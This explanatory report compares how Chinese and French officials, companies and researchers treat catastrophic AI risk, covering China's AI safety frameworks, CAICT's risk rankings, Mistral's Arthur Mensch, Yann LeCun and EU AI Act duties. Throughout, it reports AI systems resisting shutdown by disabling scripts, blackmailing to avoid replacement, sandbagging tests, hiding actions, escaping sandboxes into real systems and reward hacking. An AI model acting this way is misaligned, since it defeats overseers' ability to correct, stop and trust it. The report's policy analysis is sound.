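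This reply has limits. Yao gave his warning in June 2025, after the government had published its own text on AI risks, including loss of control, so he was no longer ahead of policy. Even an early warning shows only that the view was permitted, and we don't hear from people who thought it wiser to keep quiet. Executives' silence is hard to interpret for the same reason, because the head of a Chinese AI company who privately shared Hubinger's estimate of the odds of human extinction would have little to gain from saying so.

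Xue's doubt is the hardest of the Hong Kong remarks to attribute to the Party line. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Gao's and Gong's arguments were both consistent with that view. Xue questioned whether the people building these systems will know when the limits have failed, a question that officials who rely on those limits would need answered.

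## What does the Chinese government count as AI risk?

Chinese officials write openly about AI escaping human control. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, China's main standards body for AI safety published a document in which it asked whether self-improving AI could exceed people's ability to foresee and steer it. In the same document, it called promoting innovation the first priority and counted other countries' export controls as a safety risk. This combination is less odd in Chinese than it may seem to an American reader, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

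### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI tend to use "safety" for accidents and misbehaving systems, and "security" for attackers and spies. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, used "AI Safety/Security" in the title of a think tank's report. Chinese officials use the word for at least three aims, and they have written rules for each.

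One aim of China's AI rules is political stability. A standard that took effect in November 2025 requires developers of generative AI to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and guard against 31 kinds of risk. Some of these risks would be familiar to any Western company, but violations of "core socialist values" come at the top, according to China Media Project, and include "undermining national unity and social stability". A set of sample questions, partly produced by a body that helped to draft the standard, classifies Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. Companies cannot legally launch a model in China until they have filed it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and met the regulator's standards.

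Another aim is cybersecurity, the purpose of the 2025 rule requiring companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Officials showed the same concern in early 2026, when large numbers of Chinese users installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning in February, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, followed in March. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot. Concordia AI reports that the phrase passed a million views on the social network RedNote.

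Officials have also begun to write rules about loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. Under their policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

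Because *anquan* is so broad, a regulator with authority over it can address runaway agents without waiting for a new law. But that breadth also makes Chinese claims harder to interpret. When a company announces that its model has passed a safety test, a foreigner can't tell from the word *anquan* alone whether the testers asked the model about nerve gas or about Taiwan.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It says the term can mean either that a machine no longer works according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people have lost the ability to manage the machine. A faulty warehouse robot fits only the first meaning, while Amodei's botnet fits both. Chinese officials use the same word, *shikong* (失控), for both, so counting how often it appears in policy documents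 doesn't show how worried they are about the extreme cases.

### What the three frameworks say

The document of 14 September is the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance and has released an edition during China's Cybersecurity Week every September since 2024. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean comparison of the three editions, 26 research institutes, universities and companies helped draft the latest one.

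From the start, in 2024, the drafters considered the risk of AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from people, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted. In Version 2.0, released in September 2025, they made preventing loss of control a governing principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes a new appendix that puts human control first in its list of principles for trustworthy AI. The drafters wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

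A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described actual incidents. It reports that some models refused to stop when a user told them to, and kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real systems outside. The framework names no company, but the last description fits OpenAI's July incident.

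They conclude that such behaviour creates new problems for controlling AI, interrupting it and testing its safety. This also casts doubt on the circuit breaker they proposed earlier, which works only if the system can't disable it and someone knows when to trigger it. Xue Lan raised a similar worry in Hong Kong.

The drafters were slower to discuss open-weight models, which they call "open-source". Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of these models. It covered two risks: a flaw in a published model can spread into everything that people build from it, and criminals can more easily train their own malicious models. It proposed only that the assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

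Version 3.0 criticises both open and closed models. Users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. A closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone, outsiders struggle to check them and users can't adjust them. Criticising both suits China, whose companies are known for releasing their models' weights. Still, the complaint about closed models is reasonable, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would address much the same problem.

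Chinese legal scholars have gone further on this point than the drafters. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University write that open models don't urgently need regulation now, but that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. They find that China can't adequately assess the models' risks or track where they spread, and they propose a permanent centre to do both.

On misuse, the emphasis has moved from weapons of mass destruction towards hacking. The second edition warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and its drafters proposed keeping sensitive material in these fields out of training data. In November 2025, a central government white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI thinks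 this was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger.

The 2026 drafters give cyberattacks far more space than before. They expect attackers to carry out complex operations by typing instructions in ordinary language, and they fear that defences built on fixed rules will fail. They also describe an AI agent with a legitimate task that decides on its own to attack another system. No human intends harm in that case, so a rule aimed only at criminals would not cover it.

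Beyond these three subjects, the list includes much that American developers rarely discuss as AI safety. OhmyNews highlights threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and the limits that carbon targets place on AI. In the part on computing hardware, the drafters write that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. They classify this as a safety risk inherent in AI, in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers. An appendix on trustworthy AI adds respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

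### What a company must actually do

None of the framework's three editions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary risk guidance from America's standards agency, NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster. Such a framework usually leads to national standards, then to rules for particular industries, and finally to companies' own procedures. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 was looking for organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

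China's next step, a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, matters more for loss of control. Drafting has begun, and Concordia AI's Brian Tse says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. It might include measures like those in the latest framework, under which each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person would approve risky operations. When an agent is retired, somebody would revoke its credentials and clear up leftover processes. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure.

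These precautions are sensible, and following them would probably limit the damage from a badly behaved agent. They would be less effective against a model that hides its abilities during testing, because the person approving its permissions would be relying on the test results.

China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. When the national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI that mainly sets out what the state will support and supervise. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration of China keeps its influence through the yearly AI safety framework.

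Legal scholars have also written their own drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one of these efforts, wants the State Council to have explicit legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. He calls this power a "safety valve" and wants strict conditions on its use. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, but concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law.

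By the spring of 2026, his group and a rival one at the China University of Political Science and Law were both writing about extreme risks, including loss of control. Concordia AI was still reporting on expert drafts in October. The Chinese state could probably stop a company's training run without such a law, because it has many other ways to pressure companies. A written power would matter more for predictability, because officials would have to decide in advance what evidence should lead them to stop a training run.

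### Why a government think tank put loss of control low on its list

The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). It belongs to the industry ministry and has a central role in China's AI standards and safety tests. Its 58-page report of 24 November ranked risks by three things: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Concordia AI's summary gives these results:

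| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risks that current systems already show | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
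| Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | Not given | Not given | Low | Low |

CAICT therefore agrees with Amodei about how bad a loss of control would be but disagrees about when it might happen. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Zhang Yaqin, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua, said in a lecture in December 2025 that truly autonomous general intelligence would take another 15 to 20 years. Someone who believes Zhang's estimate could reasonably worry about data leaks before loss of control.

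However, the method gives lower priority to risks from immature technologies, which delays preparation until those technologies mature. That may leave little time if AI soon does much of the work of improving AI. CAICT tries to allow for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

Two months after the ranking, CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), in which it seems more worried. The report cites an American experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs when it faced replacement. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these, and Concordia AI couldn't say when CAICT would test the rest.

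CAICT's published tests show more clearly what it treats as urgent. In 2025 it examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes.

### CnAISDA and the leadership

In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the AI summit in Paris. It gave other countries with AI safety institutes the contact in China that they had wanted. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and uses "research network" instead of "association".

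CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Tsinghua is the central member, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there. Singer and colleagues were surprised that the members also include the China Center for Information Industry Development, which promotes industry and has little connection to AI. They suggest that it may handle administration, or may be there to argue for development against the members who worry about safety.

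CnAISDA can represent China abroad and advise the government at home. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself, although several of its members run their own tests. Its exact relationship with the government is unclear, but its leaders say they have official support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible. They suspect that Beijing backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions, and by mid-2025 they had seen no sign that it had produced stricter safety policy at home.

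Geopolitechs expects the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is promoting, to replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260's latest framework calls the new organisation an authoritative and open platform, which is consistent with that prediction. If Geopolitechs is right, the scientists who built CnAISDA could lose some influence to diplomats.

Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference in Shanghai as a test of whether China's leaders would engage with frontier safety. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time, and Concordia AI led its roundup of the event's safety news with him. His presence showed that AI matters to the leadership, but he may have attended China's biggest AI gathering mainly to promote the industry.

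Leaders had earlier shown less interest in what experts said about safety. At the CAC's World Internet Conference in November 2025, a report led by Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for international emergency protocols, including the suspension of risky experiments. The official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety. But on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that frontier models that bypass their sandboxes and attack real systems called for particular vigilance.

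### How Beijing answered the call to slow down

On 15 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded politely to the American warnings. He said that China had noted the remarks from the American AI industry and that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent [AI] from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should play the main role. In the remarks reported in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

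The Global Times and China Daily were much harsher and attacked the executives' motives. Neither newspaper sets policy, but both are state-run, and their accusations conveyed to domestic readers the refusal that Guo had avoided stating.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an article that month that two American models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems behind essential Chinese services such as banking and electricity, according to Outlook India. He called for China to strengthen AI *anquan* across the board. Chen shared the American developers' worry about models that are good at finding security flaws, but the models he named belonged to the companies that were asking China to slow down.

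These positions are consistent, given Amodei's conditions. TC260 lists export controls, which Amodei wants to tighten, as a danger, and Chen sees a stronger American model as another. A Chinese official who held both views would have no reason to object if the Americans slowed down by themselves, since fewer systems like Mythos would then exist. The same official would object to joining them on terms that keep China behind.

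Beijing openly has its own reasons for wanting AI to develop quickly. The framework's opening principles give development and safety equal weight, then make innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence. Given that priority, Beijing might well have refused a slowdown that came without export controls, but the September exchange doesn't show whether it would have, because nobody offered China a slowdown on those terms.

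### Growing agreement or a misleading likeness?

Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks reflect real concern. They concluded that version 2.0 was meant mainly for a domestic audience, although TC260 published an official English translation and the text calls for international cooperation, which could suggest it was mainly diplomacy. TC260 released it at a domestic event and not at the UN meetings a week later, and the previous edition had already led to Chinese standards. They also point out that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control, so the Party, which insists on controlling everything, has a selfish reason to fear it.

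China Media Project warns against concluding from such documents that, in the words of Anthropic's Jack Clark, "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Ten of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 safety pledge also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. China Media Project therefore interprets the pledge in light of the standard, as a Party-led effort that puts political security first.

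In 2025 its testers also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and produced statements that the government was working hard to protect every ethnic group's traditions. Alibaba's Qwen listed several programmes, including some sponsored by the government.

China's own experts have confirmed part of this criticism. In its November 2025 report, CAICT noted that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Sheehan and Singer also acknowledge that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The stronger evidence for their view comes from non-binding documents.

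The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different dangers. A censor and a safety researcher can both want to stop an AI agent from disabling its own shutdown script, or a terrorist from getting AI help with a nerve agent. They disagree about what a government might do with AI that obeys it perfectly. China Media Project counts an authoritarian state's use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in its own right, whereas Chinese regulators treat control over a model's political output as part of AI safety.

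The filing system could eventually serve both purposes. It lets the CAC block a model before its public release, a power that American regulators mostly lack. At present, the standards behind it deal largely with the content of a model's output. If the mandatory standard for agents requires developers to test for deception, resistance to shutdown and escape from sandboxes, binding rules will support Sheehan and Singer's reading. If it mainly requires identity numbers and activity logs, Chinese companies will be no more obliged than before to look for the behaviour that TC260 described in September.

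## Do French developers and officials take catastrophic AI risk seriously?

Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, calls the extreme risks of AI science fiction, yet European rules require his company to assess its most powerful models for them. President Emmanuel Macron talks about AI mainly as a race that Europe must join. But French researchers have organised a prominent international appeal for limits on AI, and the government has set up an institute to evaluate models. France would probably seem less worried than China about losing control of AI if judged only by speeches, though the legal duties on its developers might make it seem more worried than either China or the United States.

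### Mensch's case against the warnings

Mensch's doubts predate the present dispute. In April 2024 he told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in artificial general intelligence. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, notes that he was also asking for light regulation at the time. By January 2026 he found the term useful. In a podcast excerpted in Global Advisors' *Quote*, he called AGI a "north star", meaning a direction in which to keep improving a system.

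Mensch discussed catastrophic risk on 20 February 2026 in an interview with Le Monde and France Inter at the AI summit in New Delhi. Amodei had recently published a 19,000-word essay warning of biological weapons, loss of control and mass unemployment. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, Mensch dismissed such warnings as mostly distraction tactics and said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He described ChatGPT and Musk's Grok as potential instruments of thought control in the hands of a few American companies, and found it revealing that the owners of these tools are the ones who talk about catastrophe.

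Critics with no commercial interest have made the same accusation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the European organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to unfavourable scientific findings by calling for more research. He argues that the tobacco industry cast doubt on a present danger, while AI companies fill the debate with future ones.

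Mensch may be right about the companies' motive, but some of their conduct is hard to explain as a diversion. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, which would be an expensive way to divert attention. Even if he is right, a threat to elections doesn't make runaway agents any less likely, and a government can worry about both.

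Mensch's other concern is Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. On 12 May he told a National Assembly inquiry into digital sovereignty that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe keeps a meaningful share of the wealth that AI creates. According to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, he argued that the growth in cloud computing now comes from AI, and that the profitable part is turning electricity into tokens, the small units of text that customers pay for. In his view, a company that controls this part can expand into cheaper services such as storage, but one that starts with storage never earns enough to grow. He said that if Europe misses its chance, it will spend the next decade as a customer of American and Chinese suppliers.

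Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. Mensch thinks Europe has about two years to avoid losing the market, so he has little reason to give up that time for a danger he doesn't believe in.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. A French company that had built a product on those models had no say in the decision. This was Mensch's best evidence for his warning that the US could cut off access to AI. A few days later he had a working lunch with Amodei, Altman and Hassabis at the G7 summit in Evian. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, has since warned that the EU faces an unprecedented risk of being cut off from AI, as Reuters reported in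 September.

In early June, shortly before the Evian lunch, Mensch accused his American competitors of a "marketing of fear" meant to entrench monopolies. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for regulation simply to stop others from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

Mensch applies similar reasoning to weapons. In late May, Pope Leo XIV called on the world to "disarm AI" in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Next Web's *Mistral's Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* reports that Mensch answered three days later. His company's customers include the French armed forces. He told reporters that Europe's adversaries use AI, so "we do need to have our own capabilities" (RTÉ, *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism*, 2026). Amodei makes much the same argument about China when he explains why democracies can't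 slow down by more than their lead. Both men see a hostile rival as a reason to keep building AI, but Mensch doesn't think the AI itself might turn against people.

When Amodei published his essay in September, Mensch replied "Don't pace". The Italian site TecnoAndroid suggests that he opposes slowing down because Mistral is behind, which is plausible, but Mensch did not give that reason himself. A slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would help Mistral catch up, so he has more reason to fear rules that would also apply to Mistral.

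### His answer to the agent incidents

By the autumn Mensch had real incidents to explain. On 29 September he told CNBC that the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026) adds in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mensch didn't deny the underlying problem. He said agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, so companies need systems to contain them, and Mistral supplies its business customers with such monitoring.

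He went further on France Inter in October, saying that the agents that exceeded their instructions had revealed faults of design and supervision, not an ability to act independently of their developers (ABC Color, *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA*, 2026). He argued that AI is still software running on physical machines that an operator can disconnect. He said the main risk was that two or three companies might end up controlling a large part of the world's economic growth.

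Amodei could accept part of this, because he also thinks the developers' methods are at fault. He and Mensch disagree about whether a careful company can design the fault away. Calling the fault negligence implies that it can. But Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during tests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at a British government institute. If all these developers were negligent, much of the industry has failed to meet the standard of care Mensch has in mind. Alibaba's Qwen team, which considers reward hacking inevitable, would probably tell Mensch that supervision can catch the behaviour but not remove its cause.

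The off switch works if an attentive operator runs the model in a building they control. In July, Hugging Face had contained the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own test, and an operator who doesn't know anything is wrong has no reason to shut the model down. Mistral also can't shut down copies of its open-weight models running on other people's computers.

Mensch has conceded more about misuse than his talk of science fiction would suggest. He told a French inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. He claimed that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He concluded from this that the French army shouldn't let Mythos scan its code, because the resulting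 dependence would be almost impossible to reverse.

It seems at least as natural to conclude that, if he is right, several companies already have models with the kind of hacking abilities that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and some of those companies give their models away. He may have overstated what Mistral's models can do, since a chief executive who wants to be taken seriously as a rival to Anthropic has some reason to exaggerate.

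Mensch's plans for growth raise the same difficulty. He told CNBC that the American lead is "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would narrow it considerably. The company has just raised €3 billion and wants a gigawatt of computing power by 2030. As Mistral gets closer to the American developers, it becomes more likely to meet the problems they have met, and so far it has offered little public evidence that it would handle them better.

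### LeCun's technical argument

Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs in Paris. He also rejects the warnings, but on technical grounds. He thinks language models, which Mensch sells and expects to transform the economy, will never reach human-level intelligence.

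One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that there is no way back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

P = (1 − e)^n

If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Better training makes *e* smaller, but the probability of staying on course still falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.

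The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't fit the systems of 2026 very well. Mistakes are not independent, and an agent can often recover from them, since it can run the code it has written, see that it fails and try something else. If every mistake were final, Claude could hardly write most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents could not have broken into Hugging Face, which took a long chain of steps with many chances to fail.

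LeCun's argument about "world models" has held up better. A world model lets a system predict the effects of its actions before it takes them. He thinks text contains too little information for a system to learn one. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from all their training text. He therefore thinks current systems amplify human intelligence rather than replace it, and he told people around the time of the New Delhi summit that AGI may not arrive in his lifetime, Ta Nea reports.

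The gains of 2026 don't refute him on this, because they came largely in coding, cybersecurity and science, where much of the work consists of text and a computer can often check the answer. Doing that work takes a different skill from understanding how a physical object will behave.

Still, much of what the Americans fear doesn't require human-level intelligence. Amodei's botnet scenario requires agents that are good at hacking, good at coordinating and badly aligned. Such agents could hijack a hospital's computers without having a world model. LeCun's argument is more effective against Hubinger's fear that AI will kill everyone within a decade, because that would probably require a system that can plan in the physical world.

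LeCun has also called claims of existential risk complete nonsense and warned that they can serve as a pretext for regulation that strengthens already powerful companies. He made a similar accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. When an American senator expressed alarm, LeCun replied that people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence were manipulating the senator. He called their studies dubious but did not explain why agents couldn't do what Anthropic described.

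LeCun doubts that superintelligence is near because today's AI lacks world models, but his own company, AMI Labs, is trying to build them. If it succeeds, that reason for doubt will no longer hold. He expects such systems to be controllable because engineers could write safety constraints into the objectives that guide their planning. The idea is sensible, but it is still a research programme.

### CeSIA and the other French view

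The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an independent think tank in Paris, works to prevent major AI risks through research, training and policy advice. Its staff reacted to the New Delhi summit very differently from Mensch. The summit's final declaration arranged its principles under seven "chakras" and included aims such as democratising AI resources. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") summed up the result in its title. Any attempt by American executives to fill the summit's agenda with talk of catastrophe evidently failed.

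In September 2025, CeSIA and two partner organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines as world leaders met at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Nobel laureates and staff of American AI companies. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. SaferAI, another French nonprofit, grades developers on how they manage risk. In October 2024, it ranked Mistral near the bottom of the six companies it assessed.

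These groups are small and neither builds frontier models, but they show that "the French view" is partly the view of one company with very good access to the press. Mensch has been willing to discuss the subject with people who disagree. The French foreign policy institute Ifri invited him to a dialogue with Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Ifri's announcement, *AI and Systemic Risks*, mentions vulnerable infrastructure, shifts of power between countries and the lack of tools for governing AI.

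### French policy since 2023

French officials had to choose between tighter AI rules and their new national champion, Mistral, when the company was only a few months old. In autumn 2023 the EU was finishing the AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of large general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister, was advising Mistral.

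The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December compromise requires modest documentation from developers of most general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open models, and adds binding safety duties for developers of the most powerful ones. Within days, Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it would no longer produce or invent.

Macron's government has had a direct interest in Mistral from the start. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, was among the company's first investors, according to an article on the Armenian site mitk.am (2026). The article also says that in June 2025 Jensen Huang told Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies, and Macron asked which ones and offered to call them. The bank BNP Paribas, the telecoms group Orange, the railway operator SNCF and the defence company Thales later expressed interest.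 Macron can promote Mistral and still fear AI, but he would find it awkward to tell the same companies that the product might be dangerous.

In February 2025 France hosted the third in a series of international AI summits. Britain had called the first a safety summit, but France named its own the AI Action Summit, and Macron used it to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment. About 60 countries, including China, signed a final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

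The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of who feared catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fairly called the summit a missed opportunity, since its statement barely addressed the dangers he worries about.

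Ten days before the summit, the government had announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. It has no separate legal existence. It links four public bodies:

- the cybersecurity agency ANSSI
- the computer science institute Inria
- the national testing laboratory LNE
- PEReN, a government office that provides technical expertise for regulating digital platforms

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly steer INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. Its tasks include analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting regulation, and testing models' performance and reliability. French officials therefore work on some of the questions that Amodei raises. Like China's CnAISDA, INESIA is a network rather than a new laboratory. Its creation didn't change what the president says in public.

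Macron's speech at the Adopt AI 2026 conference in Paris was about "permanent acceleration". He said Europe "has no other choice than to be in the race" unless it wants to consume American or Chinese products. Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) reports that he was proud that France, like Canada, is one of very few countries outside the United States and China with a frontier model. He admitted that Europe can hardly advance without Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips.

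The dangers he discussed were economic. He told employers that replacing their junior staff with language models would be foolish, because in ten years they would need the partners those juniors could have become. He described three possible paths, rejecting "anxiety and the refusal of innovation" and preferring rapid adoption with extensive retraining. He also mentioned trust, but as something people need before they will use AI. Mensch shares the concern about work and said in October that jobs would change "quite deeply" within five years.

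Public spending is more modest than the language. In June 2026 the government announced that it would invest €655 million in AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) calls derisory beside the hundreds of billions the Americans are spending. Macron concedes that Europe doesn't match American or Chinese public investment.

### Replies from the rest of Europe

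Reuters collected reactions to Amodei's September essay from Brussels, Berlin and Madrid, but none from the French government. Germany's digital ministry said it took the developers' warnings seriously, but did not consider ending AI development a viable option for Europe, and that digital sovereignty depends on continued innovation. Amodei had proposed only slowing AI's improvement.

Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, was more open to the idea. He said the debate about an international agreement on AI risks was gaining ground, and compared some of the proposals to nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said the EU supports innovation but companies must prove their services are safe for people in the Union. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The AI Act's existing requirements, which cover Mistral among other companies, help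 explain his answer.

### What Mistral must do, whatever Mensch believes

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Outside estimates put Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, above that threshold. The new Mistral Large 4 is probably above it too, although Mensch says the company trained it with a fraction of the computing power some competitors use.

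Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and reduce risks, test the models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack (Méchin, 2026, *Pourquoi les patrons de l'IA veulent-ils freiner leur propre course ?*). Méchin suggests that these obligations help explain why AI executives now ask for caution, since more powerful models bring more duties. That seems unlikely for the leading companies, because their models passed the threshold long ago and slowing down now would not release them from any of these duties.

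The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. In early July 2025 Mensch joined dozens of other European executives in asking the EU to delay the Act's main obligations by two years. But later that month his company, Mistral, said it would sign the code. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to sign, while Meta refused.

Signatories must write a safety and security framework, set levels of risk that they will not accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model that falls under these rules. They must also assess four specific risks, on which Mensch's own public statements vary a great deal:

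| Risk that signatories must assess | What Mensch has said about it |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | The real danger, especially to elections |
| Cyber offence | Models can already orchestrate attacks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Dismissed Amodei's warnings, which include biological weapons, as mostly distraction |
| Loss of control | Recent incidents were faults of design and supervision |

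Mistral has promised European regulators that it will assess its models for loss of control, the danger its chief executive finds least convincing. It must also make a first report to the AI Office within five days of learning that one of its models played a part in a serious cybersecurity breach. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents too, but they have no comparable binding duty to assess new models for loss of control.

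A signature doesn't prove that Mistral does this work well, because much of the evidence goes to the regulator rather than the public. A developer has to publish a summary of its framework and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral publishes documentation for its models and sells a moderation tool that filters harmful text. But although it promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a frontier safety framework, it was not on METR's list of companies that had done so at the end of 2025.

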